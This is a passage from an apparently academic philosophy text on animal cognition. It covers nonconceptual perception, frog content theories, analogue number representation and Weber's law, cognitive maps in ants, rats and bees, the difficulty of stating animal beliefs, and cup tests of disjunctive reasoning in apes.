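Block (2023) argues in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* that colour perception between 6 and 11 months is typically nonconceptual. Infants see colours, since they look towards the odd one out in an otherwise uniform display. Yet they don't learn regularities that involve colour, and they don't seem to notice when an object changes colour for no apparent reason. Block's conclusion would stand even if the infants had colour concepts and failed to use them, because he counts a state as nonconceptual if concepts play no role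 in determining its content. On this definition, even a painter with a concept for every shade could have nonconceptual perceptions.

### A different kind of content, or only missing concepts?

Heck noticed that "nonconceptual" can express two different claims. According to the *state view*, having a belief requires having the concepts needed to specify its content, but being in a perceptual state does not. According to the *content view*, perceptions and beliefs have different kinds of content. The argument from the paint cards directly supports only the state view, because it shows that the customer lacks the concepts needed to specify what she sees but doesn't show what the content of her experience is made of.

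Someone could accept the state view and reject the content view. Stalnaker, for example, treats the contents of both perceptions and beliefs as sets of possible worlds. Block also thinks that perceptions and beliefs can share contents, and he applies "nonconceptual" to states. This fits the ordinary idea that people often believe exactly what they see.

Bermúdez doubts that the state view is enough on its own. If beliefs and perceptions had the same kind of content, it would be puzzling that only beliefs required concepts. A difference in content would explain this, but so could a difference in format or use. For example, a photograph and its caption may be accurate in nearly the same circumstances, although only the caption requires a vocabulary.

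Crane offers a more direct argument for the content view. After someone stares at a waterfall, the rocks beside it seem to move and also to stay where they are. Crane argues that this experience has contradictory content, which no belief could have. But someone who believes a false mathematical claim also believes something that could not be true, so the contrast between experience and belief is less sharp than it looks. The state view has better support, and it is enough to support the claim that a creature without concepts can perceive.

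### Registering light and perceiving colour

A perceptual state must still differ from a mere reaction. Burge (2014), in *Reply to Block*, distinguishes perception from *registration*. A registering state, such as the response of a light receptor in the eye, is caused by something in the environment and has the function of correlating with it. Burge denies that such a state is accurate or inaccurate. Perception begins with *perceptual constancy*, the capacity to represent a thing or property as the same while sensory stimulation varies widely.

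Colour and lightness show why this is difficult. Suppose one surface reflects 60 per cent of the light that falls on it and another reflects 30 per cent. The first sends 60 units to the eye in light of 100 units, and the second sends the same amount in light of 200 units. A receptor that only measured incoming light could not tell the two apart. But a visual system can compare each surface with its surroundings. If the surfaces in the scene reflect half the light on average, the average signal is 50 units in the dimmer light and 100 in the brighter. The first surface's signal is then 1.2 times the average and the second's is 0.6 times the average, and these ratios stay the same if the light gets brighter. Some models of colour vision make a similar assumption about the average surface and apply it separately to different wavelengths. In a scene with unusually dark surfaces, the assumption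 is false and the system gets the colours or shades wrong.

In *The Goldfish as a Retinex Animal* (1985), David Ingle tested whether fish have colour constancy. Ingle trained goldfish to swim to a patch of one colour in a multicoloured display, then changed the mixture of coloured lights illuminating it. The trained patch now sent a different mixture of wavelengths to the eye, and a patch of another colour could send the mixture that the trained patch had sent before. The fish still went to the patch of the trained colour, so they were tracking the surface rather than the light coming from it.

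The light reaching the goldfish differed from test to test, and the simplest thing the successful trials had in common was the colour of the patch. This is a good reason to mention surface colour in explaining what the fish do, even though a sceptic could say that they merely register the contrast in light between a patch and its neighbours. It is also a good reason to count the fish as mistaken if unusual lighting leads them to the wrong patch. Constancy may not be the only place where content can begin, however, since the bumblebees' mistake about their hive was one of memory. Burge can accommodate this case because he recognises memories and navigational maps that are neither perceptual nor conceptual.

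### Reference and attribution without a sentence

Burge compares the structure of a perception to the phrase "that brown body" rather than the sentence "that body is brown". The word "that" corresponds to *reference*, which picks out a particular thing, and "brown body" corresponds to *attribution*, which characterises it. The perception is accurate if the thing it picks out is a brown body, so it can be accurate or inaccurate without having the structure of a sentence.

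On this view, perception lacks predicates that can occur without being attributed to anything. Aguilera (2018), in *Why the Content of Animal Thought cannot be Propositional*, illustrates this with Burge's example "that smudge on the hill is not a body". The word "body" contributes to the thought, but the thinker doesn't attribute being a body to the smudge. Burge treats predicates of this kind as the mark of propositional thought and believes that some apes have them, which Aguilera disputes.

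The philosopher Schwarz complains that Burge stipulates this structure, and that it looks much like a sentence made of demonstratives and predicates. The complaint would be serious if Burge were describing the vehicle, but in Burge's *Perception* (2022) the structure is embedded in an iconic, or roughly picture-like, format. A visual state might attribute brownness to a body as a colour photograph does, with no separate part that means "brown".

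Block doubts that the noun phrase fits all perception, but agrees that perception isn't propositional. He holds that perception is by nature iconic, nonconceptual and nonpropositional. An iconic representation changes by degrees as the thing it represents does, and relations among such representations mirror relations among the things they represent. For instance, the further an object rotates, the more the perceptual representation of it changes.

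Block argues that perception lacks propositional structure because it lacks negation, disjunction and conjunction. Someone can see a wall as red, and so as a colour other than blue, but can't see it simply as *not blue*. Nor can anyone see a wall as *red or blue*. Seeing it as purple is different, because a purple wall is neither red nor blue. Perception does seem to combine properties, as when someone sees a thing as both red and tilted, but Block argues that this differs from joining thoughts with "and". A thinker can join any two thoughts, including "it is pure red" and "it is pure green", whereas the visual system normally can't represent one surface as both at once. The visual system also links colour to tilt only through location, so if it loses information about where the features were, it also loses information about which colour went with which tilt.

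Someone could object that perceptions are like very simple sentences, which contain no logical words. Block answers that a representation counts as propositional because of its role in reasoning, and that perceptions can't serve as premises. His answer partly depends on how one defines "propositional", since others apply the word to anything that can be true or false. The observations about "not" and "or" hold under either definition, and they are what we would expect if perception had a picture-like format.

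### Thinking that isn't propositional

Block contrasts perception with cognition, which is typically propositional. Beck argues in *Between Perception and Thought* that this contrast leaves out a large part of animal minds. Long-tailed hummingbirds, for example, often fly more than half a kilometre for nectar. If a bird returns to a flower too early, the flower will still be empty, and if it waits too long, a competitor may get there first. To choose well, the bird has to combine each flower's refill rate with the time since the flower was last emptied. A flower that has refilled for two hours at 3 units an hour holds 6 units, so it is a better choice than one that has refilled for one hour at 5 units an hour. In experiments with artificial flowers, hummingbirds timed their visits roughly this way.

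The birds can't be perceiving the nectar, which is far out of sight. But Beck sees no need to attribute sentences to them either, because they could do the calculation with analogue magnitudes, states that grow or shrink with the quantities they represent. Beck therefore places *nonpropositional cognition* between perception and propositional thought. Unlike perception, it can continue without current stimulation. People can remember or imagine things in the dark, for example, whereas vision needs light on the retina.

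Block allows that images can be part of thought, but sometimes describes them as coming in a "cognitive envelope". Beck takes this to mean a propositional frame, such as "my grandmother looks like this", followed by a picture. That may describe some human thinking, but nothing in the hummingbird's behaviour requires such a frame. Beck suggests that Block has really distinguished propositional thought from everything simpler, and Block comes close to saying so in one passage. Burge's category of pre-conceptual cognition overlaps considerably with Beck's.

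### What the frog's eye represents

A frog will flick out its tongue at almost anything small, dark and moving. In a pond this is usually an insect, but the frog will also snap at a pellet and swallow it. The visual state that triggers the snap might represent a fly, food or just a small, dark, moving thing. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if the state represents food, but has seen the pellet correctly if the state represents a small, dark, moving thing.

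A crude causal theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it, would give the frog's state the content *fly or pellet or anything else that sets off the snap*. The frog could then never be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes theories that avoid this result by appealing to biological function. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped the ancestors of today's animals survive, so pumping is the heart's function. Appealing to function works less well for the frog, because its ancestors got fed by detecting small, dark, moving things, so both the detecting and the feeding helped them survive.

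Ruth Millikan looks at the systems that use the visual state, such as the one that controls the tongue. These systems helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where the frog snapped, so she concludes that the state represents frog food. *Fly* would be too narrow, since other insects are also nourishing. Critics reply that snapping also failed to help when the fly carried a disease or a crow was standing nearby, and it seems absurd to include the absence of crows in what the frog sees.

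Karen Neander looks instead at the system that produces the state. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement but has never been able to detect whether something is nutritious, so evolution can't have selected it for doing that. Neander therefore favours the content *small, dark, moving thing*. This content still allows for error, since a frog with certain kinds of brain damage will try to catch an experimenter's hand.

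| Content | Defended by | Is the frog wrong about the pellet? |
|---|---|---|
| Frog food | Millikan | Yes |
| Small, dark, moving thing | Neander | No |
| Small, dark, moving food | Nicholas Agar | Yes |
| Nothing more definite than these options | David Papineau, Dennett | No definite answer |

Fodor agreed that biological function does not settle what the content is, but treated this as an objection to the theories. Papineau and Dennett think this indeterminacy is harmless in such a simple animal.

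*How Frogs See the World* proposes deciding what a frog's perception represents by asking which content fits the best scientific explanations of the frog's behaviour. This seems a better test than intuition. The paper concludes that Millikan's answer fails the test because it leaves out the properties of being small, dark and moving. To explain why frogs snap at pellets and ignore motionless flies, a biologist has to mention what the frog's eye can detect. Nutrition instead explains why frogs evolved the response.

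Burge reaches a similar position without appealing to such functions. In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez 2014), Burge objects that biological functions concern practical success, whereas the job of perception is to get things right. On Burge's view, what an animal perceives depends largely on what its perceptual constancies let it discriminate. A 1-centimetre insect at 10 centimetres and a 2-centimetre insect at 20 centimetres cast images of the same size on the retina. Ingle and other researchers have reported that frogs and toads choose prey by its real size when it is fairly close. If so, "small" in Neander's answer should mean a small object, not a small image.

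A sentence-like representation would not remove the indeterminacy. If the frog's brain contained an inner sentence of the form "that is F", we would still have to ask whether F meant *fly*, *food* or *small, dark, moving thing*. A sentence's structure determines how the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of its parts, but not what the simplest parts mean.

Structure does help distinguish competing contents when those contents are complex. Every triangle has three sides and three angles, so no history of encounters with triangles could separate the two properties. A thinker with one symbol for sides and another for angles could still represent them differently. Likewise, a frog with separate states for *small*, *dark*, *moving* and *food* could use the first three without the fourth. But those states could equally be words, marks on a map or levels of activity.

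Behaviour could help narrow down what a frog represents without showing that the representation has any syntax. Suppose that frogs learned to ignore pellets after swallowing a few, but kept snapping at flies of the same size, shade and speed. The description *small, dark, moving thing* would then miss a difference that the frogs could detect. If they also began to approach motionless insects after tasting one, there would be some reason to say that they represented the insects as food.

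## Magnitudes and maps in animal minds

The frog's states for *small*, *dark* and *moving* could be words, marks on a map or levels of activity. Research on animals best supports the last two. Monkeys compare quantities in a way that suggests inner magnitudes, and rats seem to plan routes on something like an inner map. Either format can represent things correctly or incorrectly, but each makes some thoughts easy and others difficult or impossible.

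### Magnitudes that stand for magnitudes

The analogue magnitudes that may guide hummingbirds to full flowers work like the column of liquid in a thermometer, which gets taller as the air gets warmer. Beck calls this the mirroring conception of analogue representation. Written numerals don't mirror quantities in this way, since a 9 is no taller or darker than a 2. Other philosophers call a representation analogue if it varies continuously, or if nobody could read or copy it with perfect precision. Lewis noted that mirroring doesn't require continuity, since the hour hand of a clock may advance in small jumps while its angle still mirrors the time of day.

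Judgements of number are a good test case. In 1998 the psychologists Elizabeth Brannon and Herbert Terrace taught two rhesus monkeys to touch four displays on a screen in order, from one item to four. The size, shape and colour of the items varied, so the monkeys couldn't rely on any of these. Brannon and Terrace then showed them pairs of displays containing five to nine items each. The monkeys had no training in ordering these numbers, but they usually touched the smaller one first, and they did better when the two numbers were further apart.

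Such judgements tend to follow *Weber's law*, which here means that the difficulty of telling two numbers apart depends on their ratio, not their difference. For example, 8 and 10 are easier to tell apart than 10 and 12, while 10 is as easy to tell from 5 as from 20 (Clarke and Beck, *The Number Sense Represents (Rational) Numbers*).

A common model explains this with noisy inner magnitudes. When an animal sees *n* items, its inner magnitude takes a value from a bell-shaped distribution centred on *n*, with a standard deviation of *w* times *n*. The constant *w*, known as the Weber fraction, measures how imprecise the animal is. To compare two displays, the animal picks the one that produced the larger inner value. The difference between the two values also has a bell-shaped distribution, with a standard deviation of *w* times the square root of n₁² + n₂². The probability of a correct choice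 is therefore

accuracy = Φ( |n₁ − n₂| / (w √(n₁² + n₂²)) ),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

Suppose *w* is 0.2. For 8 against 10, the difference is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.2 × 12.8, or 2.56. The difference is therefore 0.78 standard deviations, and 78 per cent of the normal curve lies below that point, so the animal is right about 78 per cent of the time. For 16 against 20, the difference and the standard deviation both double, so accuracy is again 78 per cent. For 16 against 18, the difference is 2, as it was for 8 against 10, but accuracy falls to 66 per cent because the standard deviation is larger.

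In this model, accuracy never quite falls to chance. Beck makes the same point about people who see rows of 28 and 29 strokes. Nobody can reliably tell the rows apart at a glance, but over enough trials people should do slightly better than guessing. With a Weber fraction of 0.2, they would be right about 55 per cent of the time. The size of the "just noticeable difference" psychologists often speak of therefore depends on the accuracy they require. If they require 75 per cent, the animal in the example can tell 8 from 10 but not 10 from 12, which it gets right 74 per cent of the time.

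We would expect Weber's law from analogue vehicles whose noise grows with their size, but the law doesn't prove that the vehicles are analogue. A digital system that rounded every number to one significant figure would also be less precise about large numbers, since it would store 18 as 20 and 180 as 200.

Brain recordings give more direct evidence about the vehicle. Clarke and Beck describe neurons in the monkey's parietal cortex that each respond most to a particular number. A neuron tuned to seven often fires for six or eight items and occasionally for five or nine, and this noise increases with the number. These neurons complicate the comparison with a thermometer, because a cell tuned to seven fires less for nine items than for seven. The relations among the neural states still mirror those among the numbers, because the cells active for seven overlap more with those active for eight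 than with those active for twelve. Jamie Roitman, Brannon and Michael Platt reported in 2007 that other parietal neurons fire steadily more, or steadily less, as the number rises. The monkey brain may therefore use both arrangements.

### Does the number sense represent number?

When there are more dots on a screen, they usually cover more of it or lie closer together. An experimenter can keep the total area of the dots constant by shrinking each dot, but then the size of the dots changes with their number. Some psychologists, including Tali Leibovich and Titia Gebuis, therefore doubt that animals and people have an inner system for number. They point out that irrelevant features influence people's judgements. For instance, people tend to give higher estimates when the same number of dots is more spread out. These psychologists argue that a system that represented number ought to ignore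 the spread.

Clarke and Beck defend the number sense by comparing it to depth perception. The visual system estimates distance from cues such as the difference between the images in the two eyes, but it represents the distance, not just the cues. It could likewise estimate number from area and density and still represent number. The comparison also suggests that the influence of irrelevant features on judgements of number doesn't rule out a number sense, since we see depth even though misleading cues can distort our judgements of it.

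Their case also rests on experiments in which area and density can't explain the results. Newborn babies heard a series of sounds and then saw displays of objects, and how long they looked depended on whether the number of objects matched the number of sounds. They couldn't have matched the two by area, which sounds lack, or by loudness, which pictures lack. In another experiment, adults judged that a display contained fewer dots when thin lines joined some of the dots in pairs. A small gap in each line greatly weakened the effect, although the gaps hardly changed the area covered and only increased the number of separate objects.

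Other critics accept that the system tracks something like number but deny that it tracks number itself, because numbers are precise and the system is always imprecise. Burge suggests that it represents "pure magnitudes" instead. Clarke and Beck reply that we should distinguish what a state represents from how it presents it. Our sense of taste plausibly represents the concentration of sodium chloride, but presents it as saltiness and not as a compound of sodium and chlorine. Similarly, a monkey's state could represent the number seven imprecisely. This reply seems right as far as it goes. An imprecise thermometer still measures temperature, and its imprecision doesn't give us a reason to think it measures some other quantity.

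Clarke and Beck conclude that the approximate number system represents whole numbers and fractions such as 3.5, but not irrational numbers such as the square root of two. Their argument is about what the system represents, and they take no firm position on the format of its states. Someone who doubts that the format is analogue could therefore accept their whole argument.

Beck has elsewhere connected the format with Evans's generality constraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* notes that Beck (2012) used pigeons' comparisons of quantities to argue for nonconceptual content. The reasoning is roughly that an animal may be able to judge that 8 is fewer than 16 and that 9 is fewer than 18, but not recombine these abilities to judge that 8 is fewer than 9. In the model above, it would be right 99 per cent of the time in the first two cases and 66 per cent in the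 third. However, Beck later pointed out that accuracy declines gradually, which makes the failure less clear-cut. The animal can compare 8 with 9, but badly, so magnitudes seem to violate the constraint by degrees.

### How maps differ from sentences

A seating chart is one of the simplest maps. With ten name cards and ten chairs, a host can make more than 3.6 million charts, each true or false depending on whether the guests sit as it shows. A host who can put Ana by the window and Ben by the door can also swap them. The parts of a map can therefore be recombined as systematically as Fodor required of thought.

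In *Thinking with maps* (2007), the philosopher Elisabeth Camp asked whether thought could take the form of maps. Her *Why Maps are Not Propositional* (2018) compares the structure of ordinary paper maps with that of sentences. The basic operation that builds sentences takes one or two items at a time, and these can be almost anything. It treats the items differently and can apply again to its own results, so "Bob loves Mary" differs from "Mary loves Bob", and either can become part of a longer sentence. Camp argues that a map can attribute things only to locations, because putting a marker on it always means that something is at that place. A map therefore can't represent a number as prime or a train as late, as a sentence can.

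Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi argued that maps contain predicates. On their account, a region of a map is like a name, and colouring it green is like adding "is forest". Rescorla (2009), in *Predication and cartographic representation*, objects that applying a predicate to one thing gives no information about other things. "There is a lake in the north" doesn't imply that there is no lake in the south. But if a map shows lakes in blue and the south is white, we naturally conclude that the south has no lakes. Rescorla calls this the Absence Intuition.

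Camp agrees that maps lack predicates but puts less weight on the idea that a blank area means something is absent. If someone sketches the route to a party and marks a petrol station by an important turning, the guests won't conclude that there are no other petrol stations on the way. Speakers of a language also draw conclusions from what others leave out. The convention about blank areas gives some maps a limited way to represent that something is missing, but it applies to everything in the key at once, whereas a speaker can use "not" to deny one thing and leave the rest open.

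General claims are harder still. A map can't represent that someone in a red shirt has a gun without also representing where that person is. To represent that everyone in a red shirt has a gun, a mapmaker would have to put red-shirt and gun markers together in particular places and rely on readers to assume that no one else is wearing a red shirt. Camp allows that a mapmaker could represent "or" with stripes or flashing lights, but this relies on an added symbol rather than on the spatial arrangement, as does joining two maps with an "or".

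Maps have a compensating strength. As Angus's map of towns illustrated, moving one mark corrects its distance from every other mark at once. Camp concludes that a map is more than a list of claims joined by "and", because a list allows partial corrections. Suppose a mapmaker prints the rivers on one transparent sheet and the roads on another, and keeps the sheets side by side. Someone could correct the course of a river and forget to move the bridge, which is impossible if both are marks on a single sheet.

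A table of coordinates that lists only positions also contains no distances to become outdated. But according to Camp, a reader of the table has to calculate the distances, whereas on a map the relations among the markers already represent them. Camp applies the same test to maps in a brain or computer. Their parts, such as place cells, need not be laid out as on paper, but changing one of the relations among them must automatically produce the matching change in what the map represents. It isn't enough that a scientist can work out an animal's position from its brain activity.

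Rescorla (2009), in *Cognitive maps and the language of thought*, uses robots to argue that such maps can support rational thinking without logical structure. The robots assign probabilities to positions on a map and revise them as evidence comes in. For example, a robot might be in a corridor with doors at 1, 3 and 8 metres. When its camera detects a door, the robot assigns each of these positions a probability of one third. It rolls forward two metres and detects another door. Only a start at 1 metre fits, so nearly all the probability moves to 3 metres. The robot has reached a sensible conclusion from its evidence, although nothing on its map corresponds to "or" or "not". A programmer has to supply the rule for revising probabilities, but the robot, like Fodor's chess program, can follow the rule without representing it.

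### Which animals need a map?

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes *inertial navigation*, in which an animal tracks its position from the distance and direction it has moved, from *cognitive maps*, which represent many things in a common framework and let the animal take detours and shortcuts. The insect vectors in the earlier examples come from inertial navigation, which biologists also call *path integration*.

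Desert ants are the best-known example of animals that navigate by path integration. An ant that runs 30 metres north and then 40 metres east can get home by running 50 metres in a direction about 37 degrees south of west. It can add each step to a running total as it goes, so it doesn't need to remember the route. If an experimenter picks up an ant at a feeder and puts it down elsewhere on open ground, the ant runs the distance and direction that would have taken it home from the feeder, then searches for the nest where it ends up.

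In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf showed how desert ants measure distance. They let ants walk ten metres from the nest to a feeder, then lengthened some ants' legs by gluing on pig bristles and shortened the legs of others. On the way home, the ants on stilts searched for the nest at about 15 metres, and the ants on stumps searched at less than 6. When the ants later made the whole journey with their altered legs, both groups searched at about the right distance. The ants evidently use something like a count of their strides. Their errors are what we would expect if each ant represented the nest as a certain number of strides away, and we can explain these results without supposing that the ants represent any other place.

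A new shortcut is not always better evidence for a map, because an animal could find a direct route between two food sites by subtracting one stored vector from another, as happened in the circuit that represents places with waves. This takes only two distances and two directions, with no information about the ground in between. To show that an animal needs a map, researchers have to rule out this calculation, and also rule out that the animal can see its goal or has learned the route from that starting point.

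Rats provide stronger evidence. John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported place cells in 1971, and O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel built a theory of animal navigation on them in 1978. O'Keefe's *Cognitive Maps, Time and Causality* later discussed how the theory bears on philosophical questions about space. In 2005 a group led by Edvard and May-Britt Moser described *grid cells* in a neighbouring brain region. Each cell fires at many spots, which form a regular pattern of triangles across the floor. The pattern persists in the dark, which suggests that the rat's own movements help keep it up to date.

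Scientists can read the rat's position from these cells, but that doesn't show that the cells are a map. A system that only kept a running total of distance and direction would also have states that changed with position, and grid cells may well be part of such a system. Stronger evidence for a map would be that the rat uses the cells to represent places where it isn't.

Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster found evidence of this in 2013. Rats searched for food in an open arena with 36 small wells and repeatedly returned to one well that served as "home" for the day. Shortly before a rat set off for home, its place cells often fired in a rapid sequence that traced a path from its current position to that well. The sequences predicted where the rat would go next, even when it had not made that journey before. A running total of its movements gives the rat a direction home, but doesn't explain why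 the cells for the places in between fire in order before it moves. These findings are consistent with a map whose parts the rat can use in new combinations.

The rat's map may still be less accurate than one on paper. Peer, Brunec and colleagues, in *Structuring Knowledge with Cognitive Maps and Cognitive Graphs*, contrast maps that preserve distances and angles with graphs that record only which places connect to which. An underground railway diagram is a graph in this sense. A passenger can use it to find a route around a closed station, but not to walk straight from one station to another. Peer and colleagues suggest that the same individual may use both maps and graphs, depending on the surroundings and the task.

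Researchers have disputed whether honeybees have maps since the 1980s. In 1986 James Gould trained bees to visit a feeder, caught them as they left the hive and released them at a different site, from which they couldn't see the feeder. They flew directly towards it, and Gould concluded that they had a map. Fred Dyer repeated the test in 1991 with a release site in a quarry, where the bees couldn't see the landmarks they knew from their usual route. These bees did not head for the feeder. Gould's bees may therefore have steered by familiar landmarks instead of using a map.

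Researchers later tracked bees with radar. Randolf Menzel and colleagues (2005) caught bees at a feeder and released them several hundred metres away. The bees first flew the course that would have taken them home from the feeder, just as the ants did. But after searching for a while, they flew straight to the hive or, in some cases, to the feeder and then the hive. In 2014 James Cheeseman and colleagues, including Menzel, used an anaesthetic to shift bees' internal clocks, which made them misread direction from the sun. The bees set off at the wrong angle but eventually got home as well as bees whose clocks had not been shifted.

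A stored distance and direction can explain the bees' first flights but not their later success, because the stored vector had already led them to the wrong place. Menzel and Cheeseman's group think the bees then used a map. Allen Cheung and other critics replied in 2014 that the bees could instead have compared the skyline or the pattern of the ground with views they remembered. This alternative is hard to rule out in open country, where a bee that has explored the area may have a useful memory for almost every spot. The radar studies make a map more plausible in bees than in ants, but the evidence is weaker than it is for rats.

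Calling a representation a map also leaves open whether the animal has concepts. Schwartz and Fresco (2025) argue in *Mapping content* that mammals' cognitive maps are probably nonconceptual because of their structure. If Camp is right about paper maps, this conclusion is reasonable for anyone who thinks concepts must combine as freely as words. By a looser standard, the reusable markers on a map might count as concepts of a limited sort.

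| | Sentences | Magnitudes | Maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness conditions | Yes | Yes, if something settles what the magnitude measures | Yes |
| Reusable parts | Words | None within a single magnitude, though the same level can measure different things | Markers and positions |
| Predication | Yes | No separate predicate; a level attributes an amount | Disputed; Camp and Rescorla say no |
| Logical operators | Yes | No | None in the spatial structure, though a key can add some |

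The formats can also be combined. An ant's vector consists of magnitudes, and a map that shows distances accurately represents them with magnitudes. Using one format also doesn't rule out using another. A rat that plans its route with a mental map could have sentence-like representations for something else, although the navigation experiments give no reason to think so.

### Can we say what an animal thinks?

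In *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (1979), Stephen Stich describes a dog called Fido who watches his master bury a meaty bone in the yard and then digs at the spot. The obvious explanation is that Fido wants the bone and believes it is there. We explain a man's trip to the refrigerator for a beer in the same way, and it would be surprising if this kind of explanation were right for people and entirely wrong for dogs.

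But it is hard to say exactly what Fido believes. He knows nothing about where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would ignore the tiny bones of the middle ear, and he might chew a plastic fake with the right flavour. If a person were this ignorant and could never learn better, we would hesitate to say they had beliefs about bones. The same difficulty arises for "meat", "yard" and "buried".

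Armstrong thought that research might eventually reveal the exact content of a dog's beliefs, but Stich disagrees. Suppose psychologists discovered every combination of shape, texture and surface chemistry that makes Fido treat something as a bone. They still couldn't report that Fido believes there is an object with a certain molecular coating in front of him, because Fido knows no chemistry. Stich's explanation is close to Davidson's point about networks of beliefs. He thinks we can state what someone believes only if their other beliefs are largely like ours, and learning more about Fido won't give him those beliefs.

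Stich concludes that the question whether animals have beliefs has no definite answer. We expect a belief to interact with desires and perceptions in certain ways, and we expect to be able to state its content. Fido's states meet the first expectation but not the second. If we deny that they are beliefs for this reason, we may also have to deny that a future scientist whose theories differ radically from ours has beliefs. If we accept that they are beliefs, Stich thinks we will have trouble explaining how they can be true or false.

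The second problem seems less serious than Stich suggests. If the master has secretly dug up the bone, Fido's state is wrong, and we can tell this without a sentence that perfectly captures its content. Stich's objection to the chemical description also depends on the rule that a report must use only concepts Fido has. Defenders of nonconceptual content reject that rule for perception, and there is a case for rejecting it for simple memories too. We could use shape and chemistry to specify which objects would make Fido's state correct, even though Fido doesn't think about them in those terms.

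Beck agrees that we are unable to state precisely what animals think, but traces the problem to format. Danón (2016), in *El pensamiento animal y su expresión lingüística*, sets out four explanations that Beck considered in 2013:

1. *Too little time.* Researchers may simply need longer. Beck answers that forty years of experiments have taught us a great deal about animal minds without bringing us closer to exact sentences.
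2. *Muteness.* Animals can't tell us what they think. But we can discover that someone prefers pears to apples by offering both, without asking. When researchers taught the chimpanzee Sarah some language, Beck adds, they were left with the puzzle of what her words meant.
3. *Unfamiliar contents.* Animals may think about things in ways that are foreign to us. Beck replies that students learn what "inertia" means, and historians learn what Aristotle meant by *psyche*. Besides, Carey's research suggests that animals share many basic representations with human infants.
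4. *Format.* Animals' thoughts may not have the structure of sentences. This is the explanation that Beck accepts.

Beck's argument for the format explanation starts from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's work on translation. Someone who hears "Schnee ist weiss" for the first time has little idea what it means, even if all the speakers agree with it. Hearing "Schnee ist kalt" and "Milch ist weiss" helps, because the same words recur in different sentences. So we translate sentences largely by translating their words. If animals' thoughts have no parts that correspond to words, we have nothing to match our words to, and our sentences can only approximate those thoughts.

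Beck compares this to translating the *Mona Lisa* into words. "A woman smiling slyly" is too general, because there are many sly smiles and the painting shows only one. A list of the colour of every tiny patch would be precise, but it would describe patches of colour instead of a woman. Similarly, a list of the keystrokes needed to type a newspaper's front page would not be about the news.

Danón accepts that differences of format cause some of the difficulty but argues that unfamiliar content causes some of it too. A historian can understand Aristotle's concept of *psyche* without finding an English phrase that means the same. The historian can only describe, perhaps at length, how the concept differs from ours. Dennett draws this distinction between *expressing* a thought in our words and *describing* it with them. Beck's claim is about expressing, so the historian's understanding doesn't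 show that unfamiliar contents are easy to express. Human infants share some of the animals' representations, but that doesn't show it either, because those representations may be just as hard to put into adult words.

Danón also argues that the *Mona Lisa* is an easier case than an animal. "Woman" omits a lot of detail but still applies to what the painting shows. Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth played the recorded screams of young vervet monkeys through hidden loudspeakers. The mother of the screaming monkey looked towards the sound, and other females looked at the mother. These other females probably lacked the concept *mother*, since they may know nothing about birth. The concept *relative* is more general but no better, because it involves descent. If format were the whole problem, a more general word should have worked, as it did for the painting.

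The example shows that the monkeys may group individuals differently from us, but it may not show that every general description fails. "That youngster goes with that female" doesn't refer to birth or descent, and it seems to fit what the monkeys did, though it is vague in the way that "woman" is a vague description of the painting.

On Danón's view, ignoring a difference in content leads us to misdescribe what an animal's thought is about, while ignoring a difference in format leads us to wrongly predict what else it can think. For example, a chimpanzee may represent another as its superior without being able to think that the other is not its superior. A dog may recognise that another dog is angry from a whole pattern of posture, sound and smell, without having a separate representation of anger that it could apply to a cat.

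Crelier (2020) uses Dennett's distinction to argue, against Beck, that we can put animals' thoughts into words. How well this works depends on the animal. We have only rough descriptions of Fido's thought about his bone, and better ones would take a lot of work. We can describe the desert ant's representation much better, although the vehicle of that representation is nothing like a sentence. "The nest is 50 metres away, 37 degrees south of west" is about the nest, not the ant's neurons, so it isn't like the list of colours or the list of keys. Metres and degrees mean nothing to the ant, but the description is precise enough for an experimenter to measure the ant's error.

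## Whether animals reason with "or" and "not"

Magnitudes and maps are poor at expressing "or" and "not", so reasoning with these connectives would be better evidence of sentence-like thought in an animal than comparing quantities or planning routes. Connectives also apply to any content. A thinker can use the same "or" to think that food is under the left cup or the right one and that a rival is asleep or away, and the same rules of inference hold in both cases.

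Psychologists usually test animals on the *disjunctive syllogism*, the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to "B". As Engelmann, Haux and colleagues (2023) recount in *Do chimpanzees reason logically?*, the Stoic logician Chrysippus described a dog that chases a rabbit to a fork with three paths. The dog sniffs the first two paths, finds no scent on either, and runs down the third without sniffing. Chrysippus wondered whether the dog had inferred that the rabbit must have taken the third path, but eventually decided it had done something simpler.

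### Two cups

In 2004 the psychologist Josep Call gave great apes a version of the problem with cups. An experimenter hides food in one of two cups behind a screen, then removes the screen and shows that one cup is empty. Apes usually choose the other cup. When Engelmann and colleagues repeated the test with 16 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda, the chimpanzees chose correctly on 95 per cent of trials. *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring when a hidden breadstick is intact or broken* (Schubiger, Fichtel and Mulcahy, 2026) reports that monkeys, dogs, pigs, goats and grey parrots have also passed versions of the test.

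The simplest rival explanation is that the animals avoid a cup they have seen to be empty and have no expectations about the other one. Call later tested this with three cups, two behind a barrier and one in plain view. The experimenter hid food in one of the two cups behind the barrier, then removed one of that pair. When the removed cup was empty, the apes preferred the remaining cup from behind the barrier to the one that had been in plain view. This preference was weaker when the experimenter had removed the food as well. An animal that was only avoiding empty cups would have had no preference in either case.

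The animal may instead mark both cups as places where the food might be, then cross one off. It then chooses B because the food may be there, without concluding that it must be. Brian Leahy and Susan Carey suggest an even simpler account, in which animals and young children imagine a single outcome and treat it as fact. On this account, a chimpanzee guesses that the food is in A, sees that A is empty and changes its guess to B. It doesn't need "or" because it never considers two possibilities at once.

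### Three and four cups

Mody and Carey introduced a harder test for children in 2016. The experimenter hides one reward in a pair of cups, A and B, and a second reward in another pair, C and D, then shows that A is empty. B must now hold a reward, while C and D each have an even chance of holding one. A child who reasons by the disjunctive syllogism should choose B every time. A child who only tracks which cups might hold a reward should choose equally among B, C and D. A child who guesses one location for each reward should choose B half the time, being as sure of the guess between C and D as of B.

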